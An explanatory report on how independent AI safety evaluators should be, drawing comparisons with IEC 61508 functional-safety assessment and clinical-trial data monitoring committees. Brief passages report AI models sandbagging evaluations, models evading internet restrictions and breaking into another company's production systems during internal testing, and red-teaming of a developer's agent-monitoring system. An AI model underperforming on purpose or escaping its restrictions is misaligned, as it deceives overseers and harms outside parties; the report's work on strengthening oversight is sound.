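# How independent AI safety evaluators should be, and how to structure that independence

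## What does it mean for an AI safety evaluator to be independent?

An AI safety evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI model, or examines the safety practices of the company that trained it (the developer), and reports a judgement. An evaluation is third-party when the evaluator is neither the developer nor one of its customers. Governments, buyers and the public hope third parties will give them a verdict they can trust more than the developer's own, so they want evaluators to be independent. But independence can mean several different things. A laboratory that takes no money from a developer may still depend on that developer for every fact in its report, and may have seen far less than a consultant the developer pays.

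Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define them as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so the systems that qualify change as the field advances. They use capability rather than computing power or money spent because it bears more directly on risk.

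### What evaluators examine

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), in most outside testing so far, developers have given evaluators API access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Evaluators can send requests to the model through this software connection and see its responses, but they see little of the company behind it.

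The tests vary. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes large sets of questions that software marks automatically, and tasks in which the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The institute also employs specialists to probe a model by hand, called red-teaming, and runs studies that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. The hand-run methods give a deeper picture but cost more, so they cover fewer dangers.

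Developers publish their own account of a model's tests in a document called a system card, which often includes outside findings. A safety case is a more ambitious document. It argues that a system is safe enough by setting out a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the sample claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". An evaluator who reviews a safety case looks for bad reasoning, such as treating the failure to find a danger as proof that none exists, and may not run any tests.

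Testing a model is narrower than auditing a company. A test might establish that a model refused to help with a cyberattack in 99 of 100 attempts. An auditor would want to know whether the company is selling the same version that the evaluator tested, who inside the company can switch the refusals off, how hard it would be to steal the model, and what happened the last time the safety team asked for a delay. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims that assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They warn against judging the risk from a whole organisation by the test results of one component, such as the model.

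That warning applies most strongly to internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, often before any public release. A test that the developer schedules around a product launch comes too late to prevent harm before the launch. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

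METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt to assess companies instead of individual model releases. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR also evaluates individual models, and its list of 2026 publications includes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

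### Five dimensions of independence

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier developers largely control what an evaluation covers, who carries it out, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. An evaluator can be free of some of these controls but not others, so it helps to divide independence into five dimensions: organisational, financial, personal, informational and editorial.

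Organisational independence concerns who appoints the evaluator's head, sets its priorities and could close it down. A developer's own safety team lacks this independence because the developer governs it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. An outside body would have the same weakness if the developer appointed half its board.

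Financial independence concerns who pays the evaluator. The obvious abuse is a fee that depends on a favourable result, and a contract can forbid it. But an evaluator on a flat fee may still soften a finding to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries have repeatedly run into trouble by letting companies choose their own auditors.

Independence also has a personal dimension, because evaluators can have their own ties to a developer even when their employer is financially independent. An evaluator who holds shares in the developer, and whose report could delay its main product, could lose money by being candid. This is awkward in AI because many people with the right expertise hold such shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from direct holdings in the company under audit and let others take part if they disclose theirs. They fear that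 a total ban would leave too few qualified people.

Informational independence means that the evaluator can get evidence that the developer did not select. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, METR reported limited access to information about the model and warned that its set-up could not withstand sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model under test. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, cites this evaluation as a reason to give European regulators deeper access. This kind of failure can occur even if no one lies, because the evaluator may have no way of noticing what the developer leaves out.

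The last dimension is editorial control, meaning who decides what reaches the public. The companies in METR's pilot had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could, however, remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a removal only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting detail was removed without readers being told. A company could also have left the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, and the public might never have learned that it had taken part.

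### How the dimensions come apart

A hypothetical evaluator, the Calder Institute, gets its funding from a charitable foundation. Its trustees have no connection with any AI company, its staff own no shares in one, and its contract lets it publish whatever it concludes. A developer asks Calder to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and provides one checkpoint, ten days of API access and a summary of its own tests. Calder publicly reports that it found nothing alarming. It never learns that a later checkpoint, which the developer is about to release commercially, scored much higher on the developer's internal biology tests, or that the company's engineers already use a version that refuses nothing.

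Every sentence in Calder's report is true, but the report will mislead anyone who relies on it. Calder is about as independent as it could be on four of the dimensions, but it has almost no informational independence. Its independence on the other four makes matters slightly worse, because it lends credibility to evidence that the developer picked. A consultancy paid by the developer and given access to the developer's internal records might have found the later checkpoint in an afternoon, though it might not have published that finding.

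Calder has a partial counterpart in real life. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It discloses that it uses a significant amount of free model access from those companies, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. That access is worth money and only the developers can supply it, so financial and informational dependence are harder to separate than a list of five suggests.

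*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that can choose its methods, interpret its results and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep operating over time. In the paper's study of twelve African evaluation projects, researchers who designed the tests but did not control the resources needed to run them never achieved more than partial independence. That result follows partly from the definition, which already requires the ability to run tests, and twelve projects is a small sample. The more informative finding is how often different organisations controlled the test design and the resources.

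### Fact, appearance and authority

Accountants draw a distinction that applies to all five dimensions. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), the rulebook of the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, requires auditors to be independent both in mind and in appearance. Auditors are independent in mind if no improper influence affects their conclusions. They lack independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would probably conclude that their integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

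The profession needs the second requirement because people can inspect a list of shareholdings but not a state of mind. An evaluator's declared interests and past employment may not show how fair they are. Someone who left a developer six months ago may judge it completely fairly, though readers would still have grounds for doubt. A colleague whose declaration of interests shows no conflicts may be hoping for a job there next year. A rule about past employment would exclude the first person but not the second.

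Other things besides money can bias an evaluator's judgement. ICAEW names five threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy (promoting the client's position), familiarity and intimidation. Self-review is easy to overlook in AI. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers sometimes hire outsiders to design specialised tests that their own staff cannot. If the same outsiders later certify that the developer's testing was adequate, they are judging their own work.

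Familiarity and the fear of losing access are harder to police, and the best account of them comes from an evaluator. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of its pilot and smaller decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the disclosure shows them to be wrong. Readers can accept that and still be cautious about the report because METR had something to lose. They would not have known about this reason for caution without the disclosure.

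Authority, meaning what an evaluator's findings can compel, is separate from independence. A fully independent evaluator might publish a report that the developer ignores, while the developer's chief executive can halt a release but has no independence from the company. Evaluators have often been modest about their authority. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a statement in which METR said that nobody should regard its early, informal work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. Looking back on its first year, the UK AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify any system as safe. That view reflects the tests of the time, but even with better tests, a power to block a product is only as good as the evidence behind it. Such a power also gives the developer a much stronger motive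 to influence whoever holds it, so evaluators with more authority need more independence.

### Expertise and distance

The people who know most about an AI system tend to have the closest ties to its developer. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but come from an interested party, while disinterested outsiders often lack the access they need to judge the risk. The Frontier Model Forum likewise credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and outsiders with independent methods and a fresh perspective. Neither source attributes this divide to current market conditions. People learn much of what matters about a frontier model by building it, and the developer decides who else gets access to that knowledge.

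Attempts to close the gap usually bring the evaluator closer to the company. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Charnock and colleagues describe as previously unknown. An evaluator with only API access could not have done that work. But three weeks of daily contact with a company's staff can also start to build familiarity between them and the evaluator.

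The tension is more severe for some questions than for others. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that outsiders may know more than the developer in highly specialised or classified fields. A government biologist can judge a model's advice on pathogens without having met anyone who trained it, so distance from the developer matters little there. But distance is a serious handicap in judging whether a developer's internal monitoring works, because hardly anyone outside the company has seen it.

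Two older fields have had to decide how separate an assessor should be from the work being assessed. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes safety-related control systems, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system, work when needed. It requires the assessor to be more independent when the possible accident is worse. Clinical trials instead focus on one conflict of interest, that of the sponsor, who runs and pays for the trial and has a stake in its result. To address it, a committee of outside experts reviews the data as it accumulates and recommends whether the trial should continue.

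## How does functional safety decide how independent an assessor must be?

In functional safety, how independent an assessor must be depends on both the harm an accident could do and how heavily people rely on the equipment that should prevent it. The field's general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through which national committees agree on technical standards. The IEC published the first edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, in 1998 and the second, which is still in force, in 2010. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls IEC 61508 probably the most widely accepted generic standard on functional safety.

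When a sensor in a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system detects dangerous pressure in a reactor, a controller shuts a valve to cut off the feed. Engineers call this a safety function. Before the 1980s, they built the control logic from simple electrical relays. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in the university textbook chapter *Functional Safety* that many engineers distrusted the programmable controllers that came next, because software was harder to check and its faults could stay hidden for years. Industry wrote the standard IEC 61508 to settle when engineers could rely on such systems.

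### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for how reliably a safety function must work, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Engineers set the level by comparing how often an accident would happen without the function to how often the company or its regulator will tolerate one. One scale applies to functions that act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another to those that act more often or all the time, such as railway signalling.

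| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level allows a tenth as many failures as the level below it. IEC also doesn't let anyone claim a lower failure rate for a single system than the lowest in the SIL 4 row.

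The figures look more exact than they are. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a valve will wear out at random. A mistake in a specification or a program causes a systematic failure, which can recur under the same conditions until someone corrects the design. IEC's draft of the third edition (2025) says that engineers generally cannot put a probability on systematic failures. It still lets them claim that a function meets its target if they have met all the standard's requirements, so somebody has to judge whether they have.

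That judgement is the functional safety assessment. Nunns distinguishes it from an audit in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*. Auditors check that staff followed procedures, whereas assessors must also decide whether the work is good enough to achieve safety. According to Lundteigen, assessors spot-check main documents, such as the hazard analysis, and question the people who did the work. One or two assessors typically spend a few days preparing and one or two days on the visit. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

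### Person, department, organisation

The standard has three grades of independence. In the definitions that IEC (1997) circulated in the final draft of the first edition, each grade describes the assessor's relation to one phase of the work:

- An independent person takes no part in the activities of that phase and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
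- An independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisations "by management and other resources".

The definitions apply to each phase separately, so an engineer who helped with the hazard analysis can count as an independent person when assessing the software. That engineer would be badly placed to notice a mistake in the hazard analysis that the software reproduces.

Two tables set the minimum grade. The first is based on the consequence of a failure. It covers the phases before engineers build the safety equipment, including hazard analysis, choosing SILs and planning, and the phases afterwards, from installation through operation and modification to decommissioning. The second is based on the SIL and covers the design and construction of the equipment and its software. If a system carries out several safety functions, the highest SIL applies.

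In IEC's 1997 draft, the typical consequences for the first table are a minor injury (A), one death or serious permanent injuries (B), several deaths (C) and very many deaths (D). The entries in the two tables follow the same pattern, so one grid can show both.

| Assessor | Consequence A, or SIL 1 | Consequence B, or SIL 2 | Consequence C, or SIL 3 | Consequence D, or SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
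| Independent person | Minimum | X1 | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | No rule | X2 | X1 | Insufficient |
| Independent organisation | No rule | No rule | X2 | Minimum |

"Insufficient" means an assessor of that grade is too close to the work. "No rule" marks grades that exceed the minimum, which a company may choose to use. The labels X1 and X2 come from the 2010 edition. Its SIL table appears in *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from Yokogawa, which supplies industrial control systems.

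X1 and X2 are alternatives. The company works out which one fits its system, and unless a standard for its own industry settles the matter, it should record its reasons. IEC's draft lists five factors that favour X2, the stricter option:

- lack of experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- greater novelty of design
- greater novelty of technology
- less standardised design features.

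Once X2 applies, the draft treats X1 as not recommended. Yokogawa says more loosely that an independent person can assess a SIL 2 function but a department is preferable. That advice is too weak for a novel or complex system, where a department is the minimum.

The draft does not say how many of the factors must be present or how strong they must be. The company being assessed decides this, and it saves money and trouble if it decides that its design is ordinary. The draft also only "highly recommends" the minimum grades, and a company that uses a lower one should explain why, so the scheme is closer to "comply or explain" than to a prohibition.

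Companies also misjudge the required independence by accident. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), by a consultant who trains engineers in the standard, reports widespread confusion about the step from SIL 2 to SIL 3. An uninvolved colleague from the design department may be an acceptable assessor at SIL 2 but is never sufficient at SIL 3. Many organisations discover this late in a project, when the assessors already belong to the delivery team. Intertek has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells independent assessments, but the table supports it.

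Under the two tables, the same plant can need different assessors for different stages of work. Suppose an explosion could kill very many people, but relief valves and blast walls make it so unlikely that the electronic shutdown needs only SIL 1. An independent person may assess the shutdown's design, but an independent organisation must assess the hazard analysis. This difference is reasonable because all the later work depends on the hazard analysis, and the low SIL is safe only if that analysis was right about the valves and walls.

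### A SIL 2 function with an unfamiliar sensor

Suppose a company is building a reactor in which the pressure would reach a dangerous level about once every ten years. A burst would probably kill the one operator who works nearby, and the company will tolerate a burst no more than once in 5,000 years, so the shutdown function may fail at most once in 500 emergencies. That is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the function needs SIL 2. One death is consequence B, so the project falls in the second column of the grid under either table.

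If the company used a sensor and controller that it had installed many times before, X1 would apply, and an engineer from the design department who had no part in the work could do the assessment. But the designers have picked an optical sensor that relies on built-in software to interpret its signal. Nobody at the company has used one, the technology is new, and the software adds complexity, so X2 applies to the design phase. The assessor must come from a department that has no responsibility for the design.

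The choice is less clear for the hazard analysis. A new sensor does not change what happens when a reactor bursts, so if the reactor is of a familiar type, the company could defend choosing X1 for that phase, but it would need to write down why.

A more dangerous reactor would need a more independent assessor. If a burst could kill several people, the consequence would be rated C, and at least an independent department would have to assess the hazard analysis. If the same system also performed a SIL 3 function with the unfamiliar sensor, an independent organisation would have to assess the design phase.

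### When part of the same company counts as independent

Under a note in IEC's draft, a company may be able to use an internal unit even where the table calls for an independent organisation, the strictest grade. The unit must be skilled in risk assessment and separate from the main developers in management and resources. Under the same note, a small company may have to hire an outsider even where the table calls only for an independent person, if everyone with the right knowledge worked on the project.

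The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health wrote this permission into its advice for mining equipment. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the IEC table to three SILs and calls the top grade of independence "third party", which it defines to include a division or subsidiary with separate management and resources.

A division and the project it assesses have the same chief executive, who can replace the head of either. Both suffer if a delayed product hurts the company's profits. The strictest grade therefore protects the assessor from the project's managers but not necessarily from the company's. In AI evaluation, such a division would not count as a third party.

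There is still a case for the note, because an internal unit may understand the equipment better than any consultant and may stay with it for decades. It may also be harder to pressure, since a project manager can choose a different consultant next time but usually cannot dismiss a safety division that reports to the board. IEC's wording does not capture this difference because its test is based on whether the assessor's management is separate, not on who can end the assessor's work.

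### What other industries grade

Standards for particular industries also try to match the checking to the danger, but they grade different things.

The process industries, such as chemical plants and refineries, use an offshoot of IEC 61508 called IEC 61511. Nunns describes its independence requirement as more relaxed because it does not depend on the SIL or the consequences of failure. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person who was not on the project's design team, but the other members can be designers. IEC 61511 is more specific about timing. Lundteigen lists five stages at which assessors may examine a system, and the assessments before start-up and at regular intervals during operation are mandatory. A refinery accident can kill as many people as a failure in most of the systems that IEC 61508 covers, so a smaller danger cannot explain the looser rule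 on independence.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily the driver could keep control. The standard then assigns each check a grade of independence:

- I0: the company should carry out the check and, if it does, must use someone other than the person who did the work.
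- I1: the company must carry out the check, again with a different person.
- I2: the checker must come from outside the team and report to a different immediate superior.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

In the 2018 edition, a functional safety assessment needs I3 at level D, I2 at level C, I0 at level B and nothing at level A. Even I3 does not require an assessor from a different company. The review of the hazard analysis, however, needs I3 at every level. The hazard analysis determines the level, so a team that wrongly rated its own hazard as minor would otherwise also get a less independent reviewer. IEC 61508 reduces the same problem by basing the required independence in the early phases on the potential consequences, although the company must still estimate those correctly.

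European railway rules keep the assessor outside the project at every safety integrity level (SIL). In the 2003 edition of EN 50129, the standard for railway signalling, the SIL determines how separate designers, verifiers and validators must be. Verifiers check each phase against its inputs, and validators check the finished system against its safety requirements. The assessor may belong to the supplier or the customer only if the safety authority agrees, and must then report directly to that authority. This reporting line gives the assessor some protection from an employer's displeasure, which IEC 61508 does not require for an internal unit. The European Union's 2013 regulation on railway risk assessment likewise accepts both internal and external assessment bodies, provided they are independent and competent.

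DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires independence for more tasks when the possible failures are more severe. Its objectives depend on the worst failure the software could contribute to, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). It requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, 18 of 69 at level B, 5 of 62 at level C and 2 of 26 at level D. For verification, independence means only that someone other than an item's author, or a software tool, checks the item. At levels C and D, all the objectives that require independence concern quality assurance, so the author can be the only person who verifies the code.

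| Standard | What sets the requirement | What changes as the danger grows |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Consequence or SIL, with novelty and complexity | How far the assessor must be from the work |
| IEC 61511 | One rule for all systems | Nothing |
| ISO 26262 | Automotive level A to D | Whether an assessment is necessary, and the assessor's distance |
| EN 50129 | SIL | Separation among designers, verifiers and validators |
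| DO-178C | Software level A to E | How many objectives need a second pair of eyes |

DO-178C can use a modest definition of independence partly because a government authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, certifies the aircraft. It also has the advantage of letting a software team reserve independent checks for the items where a missed error would do the most harm, while the IEC scheme sets one grade of assessor independence for a whole phase.

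IEC is now extending its grades of independence beyond the assessor. The first edition left the independence of verifiers to the standards for each industry. The draft third edition adds a binding annex with separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. National committees finished voting on that edition on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's 2026 edition of the machinery standard IEC 62061 similarly adds requirements on the independence of people who verify and validate software.

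### Why the required distance rises

Intertek explains the grades of independence as protection against self-confirmation bias, people's tendency to find their own work sound. Each grade removes another source of this bias. An independent person did not make the design decisions. An independent department is also less likely to share the designers' deadline and immediate boss, and an independent organisation has its own management and resources.

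SIL 4 needs a more independent assessor than SIL 1, partly because a mistake can do more harm and partly because experience corrects mistakes about SIL 1 much sooner. A function in constant use at SIL 1 may fail dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours. A hundred machines running continuously reach that total in six weeks, so a badly wrong claim should soon come to light. At SIL 4, the limit is one failure in 100 million hours, which the same machines would take more than a century to reach, so people must rely on the assessor's judgement instead of an operating record.

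The same reasoning explains the five factors. A familiar, standardised design has a history of failures that anyone can examine. A new design has little or no history, and a complex one has more places where a systematic fault could go unnoticed. Sammarco and Fries make the link explicit by adding "lack of service history" to their list.

The standard calls for a more independent assessor when a technology is newer, but the newer it is, the fewer people outside the design team understand it, and the harder it is to find a suitable assessor. To address this, IEC's draft also requires assessors to be competent for the task and gives them access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. These requirements apply at every SIL, so a company that uses a less independent assessor for a less dangerous system must still give that assessor full access to the evidence.

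An assessor's independence cannot make up for the lack of a reliable way to check a system, and IEC has restricted some technologies rather than rely on a more independent assessor. Lundteigen explains that the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions because trained systems are hard to specify, understand and predict. IEC's draft of the third edition would allow some classes of AI software, one of them only with extra requirements from another standard.

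The exact steps are a matter of convention. Each SIL has a numerical target for failure rates, but the draft's clause on assessment gives no data or calculation to show that a department finds more errors than a person, or how many more. Requirements also differ between industries. A refinery needs one outsider on the team, while a SIL 4 system under the general standard needs an independent organisation. This difference would be hard to explain if engineers had measured the benefit of each step.

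### Payment, appointment and publication

The IEC scheme covers the other dimensions of independence much less thoroughly. The assessment clause in IEC's draft requires someone to appoint the assessors but does not specify who. It has no rule on who pays them, or on whether they may own shares in the company or hope to work for it later. It also does not require anyone to publish the result, so people who live beside a plant may never learn that its assessors gave only a qualified acceptance.

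Both the assessors and the managers responsible for the phase under assessment must approve the assessment plan, which sets the scope and names the documents the assessors will use. Managers therefore cannot impose a narrow scope without the assessors' agreement, but an assessor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to agree to one.

Such conflicts are likely in this market. Yokogawa sells safety systems and also offers to assess safety systems of any brand. Intertek offers to help a client plan its assessment strategy and then to carry out the assessment as the independent organisation. Neither arrangement necessarily breaches the standard, since neither selling equipment nor planning an assessment is the same as designing a particular plant's safety function. Yet an outsider could reasonably doubt whether Yokogawa would assess its own controllers as strictly as a competitor's.

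Professional norms fill some of the gaps. Nunns, writing for the engineering company ABB, warns that project teams may draw assessors into arguments about costs, deadlines and how to fix the problems the assessors find. The article recommends a written code of conduct under which assessors give advice only when this cannot compromise their independence. The *competency framework for independent safety assessors* from the IET, a professional body for engineers, treats maintaining independence as part of an assessor's behavioural competence. Accreditation adds firmer rules, such as the ban in ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, on paying inspectors in a way that influences the results. But a company can comply with IEC 61508 without using an accredited body, and none of these protections becomes stricter as the SIL rises.

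The omissions matter less where someone else has the power and the motive to check. Lundteigen notes that companies in many industries must give authorities evidence of safety before they can sell a product or keep a plant running. A plant's owner also has reason to want an honest assessment, since an explosion would destroy its property and might put it out of business. That motive is weaker when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

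The grading also stops at "independent organisation", a category too broad to deal with these problems. A subsidiary of the developer, a consultancy that gets half its income from the developer and a state inspectorate can all qualify, and the IEC table has no separate levels for them, even for a system whose failure could kill very many people.

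## How do clinical trial monitoring committees stay independent of the sponsor?

A data monitoring committee (DMC) is a group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results while the trial is still running. The sponsor, often a drug company, chooses and pays the members. IEC 61508 has no rules for an assessor with ties like these. Clinical trial rules accept the ties and try to limit the harm they can cause, mainly by keeping the sponsor from seeing the results the committee is judging.

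### Why an outsider has to see the results

A typical large trial randomly assigns patients to get either the new drug or a placebo or standard treatment. The trial is usually blinded, so neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting what. Blinding keeps people's hopes for the drug from biasing the results, but it also hides harm. Suppose 44 patients in a trial of a diabetes drug have had heart attacks. Diabetes makes heart attacks more likely, so a doctor cannot tell whether the drug caused any particular one. If the drug and placebo groups are the same size, 22 heart attacks in each would be no sign of harm, but 32 in the drug group and 12 in the placebo group would mean the drug may be dangerous, and somebody needs to find that out before the trial ends.

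The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale, gives a similar example in its guidance for sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The sponsor could easily compare the treatment groups' interim results itself, but knowing them could affect how it runs the trial. Trials that last for years often need changes for innocent reasons, such as a new diagnostic test or a shortage of volunteers. A sponsor that knew its drug was doing badly in patients over 75 might stop recruiting them and give slow enrolment as the reason. Even a scrupulous sponsor could not prove that the results had not influenced its decision, and the FDA warns that nobody could measure or correct the resulting bias. Investigators, the doctors who enrol and treat the patients, may also recruit different patients or watch them more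 closely if they know of an early trend.

In 1967, an advisory group to the US National Heart Institute proposed a formal monitoring committee. It reasoned that people closely involved in a trial might not be fully objective about its early results. Large government-funded trials were the first to use committees, and drug companies followed as more of their trials measured deaths and serious illness. When the FDA announced *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that would replace its 2006 guidance, it estimated that about 1,480 of the trials it regulates have a committee.

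### When a trial needs a committee

US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give informed consent. For other trials, the FDA only gives advice. In 2006 it recommended a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. It also suggested considering one if the treatment might be seriously toxic, if the patients were fragile, or if the trial was large, long and spread over many hospitals. It said most trials did not need one, including early trials and short trials of drugs that relieve symptoms. A committee is also of little use if the trial will end before its members can act, although the sponsor can schedule pauses for them to review the results before more patients join.

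The FDA's 2024 draft guidance encourages wider use of monitoring committees. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024) point out in *How to Run DMC?* that the draft drops the advice against committees in early trials and adds reasons to have one, such as limited experience in the area of treatment. In July 2026 the FDA still listed the draft as not in effect, so the 2006 guidance still stood.

The equivalent text in Europe is the European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005). The EMA expects a committee in nearly all trials on life-threatening diseases, even if the treatment is only meant to make patients more comfortable. It may also want one for trials in children, who are less able to describe what is wrong with them. ICH E6(R3), the 2025 edition of the international guideline on good clinical practice, lets the sponsor decide whether to have a committee.

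The danger to patients therefore helps decide whether a trial has a committee, but not how independent its members must be, the reverse of the approach in IEC 61508.

In its *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), EMA allows the sponsor's own staff to join the group that reviews safety in early trials, because they may hold most of the knowledge about the drug at that stage. The group must have enough independent members that the drug's developers do not make decisions alone. The sponsor should call this mixed group something other than a DMC, such as a safety review committee, because EMA reserves that name for committees whose members are all independent of the sponsor.

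### From charter to recommendation

The sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial on its behalf, appoints the data monitoring committee (DMC). Most members are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. Three members can be enough. Trials with unusually high risks may add an ethicist, and some committees include a person who has the disease but is not in the trial.

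Either the sponsor or the committee writes a charter, and the other agrees to it. The charter covers when the committee will meet, what its reports will contain, who may see the interim results, who may attend each part of a meeting and how to handle conflicts of interest. They also agree on a statistical plan for when to consider stopping early. They should settle this before anyone compares the treatment groups, so that nobody can adapt the rules to suit the results. The FDA may ask to see the charter in advance. According to Tobolowsky and colleagues, the draft also recommends procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, including telling the FDA why. These procedures would make it harder for a sponsor to quietly get rid of a committee it finds inconvenient.

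A statistician then has to combine the outcomes with the list of who received which treatment. The person who designed the trial's statistics knows the trial best, and the FDA acknowledges that using that person has mostly worked well. But when the trial's managers discuss a change, such as a new endpoint (the outcome used to judge the drug), a statistician who has seen the results will know which option favours the drug and may reveal it by a facial expression. The FDA therefore thinks it is usually safest for the statistician who sees the results to work outside the sponsor and take no part in such discussions. It concedes that an outsider on contract to the sponsor may still feel some pressure.

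The committee's meetings have an open and a closed session. In the open session, members can ask the sponsor and the investigators about recruitment, dropouts and the quality of the data, and the sponsor can pass on news from other trials. Only the members and the statistician attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. If a sponsor insists on sending someone to the closed session, the FDA recommends that the members also have the option of meeting alone.

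| Information | Committee and its statistician | Sponsor during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, dropouts, data quality | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes for all patients combined | Yes | Only staff who need them for their work |
| Outcomes by treatment group | Yes | No, with rare exceptions |
| Minutes of closed sessions | Yes | No |

A sponsor can infer whether a drug works even from outcomes that combine all the patients in a trial. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, imagine a cancer trial in which doctors expect 15% of patients on the standard treatment to survive two years. If 25% of all the patients in the trial survive that long, the sponsor will probably conclude that the new drug works, without knowing who received it.

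The committee keeps separate minutes for each session and normally does not release those from closed sessions until the trial is over, when the FDA may ask for them. After each meeting it sends the sponsor a written recommendation, usually to continue as planned. These recommendations are almost always advisory, so if the committee recommends a change, it should include enough data for the sponsor to decide, but no more. FDA staff generally avoid seeing interim results too, because they may have to rule on the sponsor's requests to change the trial.

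The committee needs to know which group received the drug. Some sponsors label the groups only A and B, hoping to keep the members objective. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats, did this. By the time its committee learned which group was which, there had been 33 sudden deaths on the drugs and 9 on placebo, and total deaths were 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo. The committee promptly recommended stopping the trial, and Fleming and colleagues think the labels may have delayed that recommendation. The FDA also recommends giving members the true assignments, but it suggests sending the key separately from the report in case someone loses a copy.

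Other sponsors have tried to show the committee only safety data. A drug that prevents blood clots will also cause some bleeding, and members cannot judge whether the bleeding is acceptable unless they know how many heart attacks the drug has prevented. Full access has also helped committees catch mistakes. Fleming and colleagues describe two trials in which the members noticed odd patterns and discovered that the treatment groups had been swapped in the report they were given.

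### Who cannot serve

FDA and EMA guidance both exclude the sponsor's employees, anyone else with a significant financial interest in the outcome, and the trial's own investigators from monitoring committees. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment, which it calls an intellectual conflict of interest, and people whose relationships with the investigators or the sponsor's staff could affect their objectivity. The EMA also considers it a non-financial conflict of interest if members expect to be authors of the trial's publications.

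Ties to a rival company can bias a member against the sponsor's product. A consultant to a competitor may gain if the trial fails, and a person who sits on two committees in the same field knows confidential results from both. EMA tells sponsors to avoid members who sit on another sponsor's committee for the same disease. The FDA's 2006 guidance asks sponsors only to identify and disclose service on committees for competing products.

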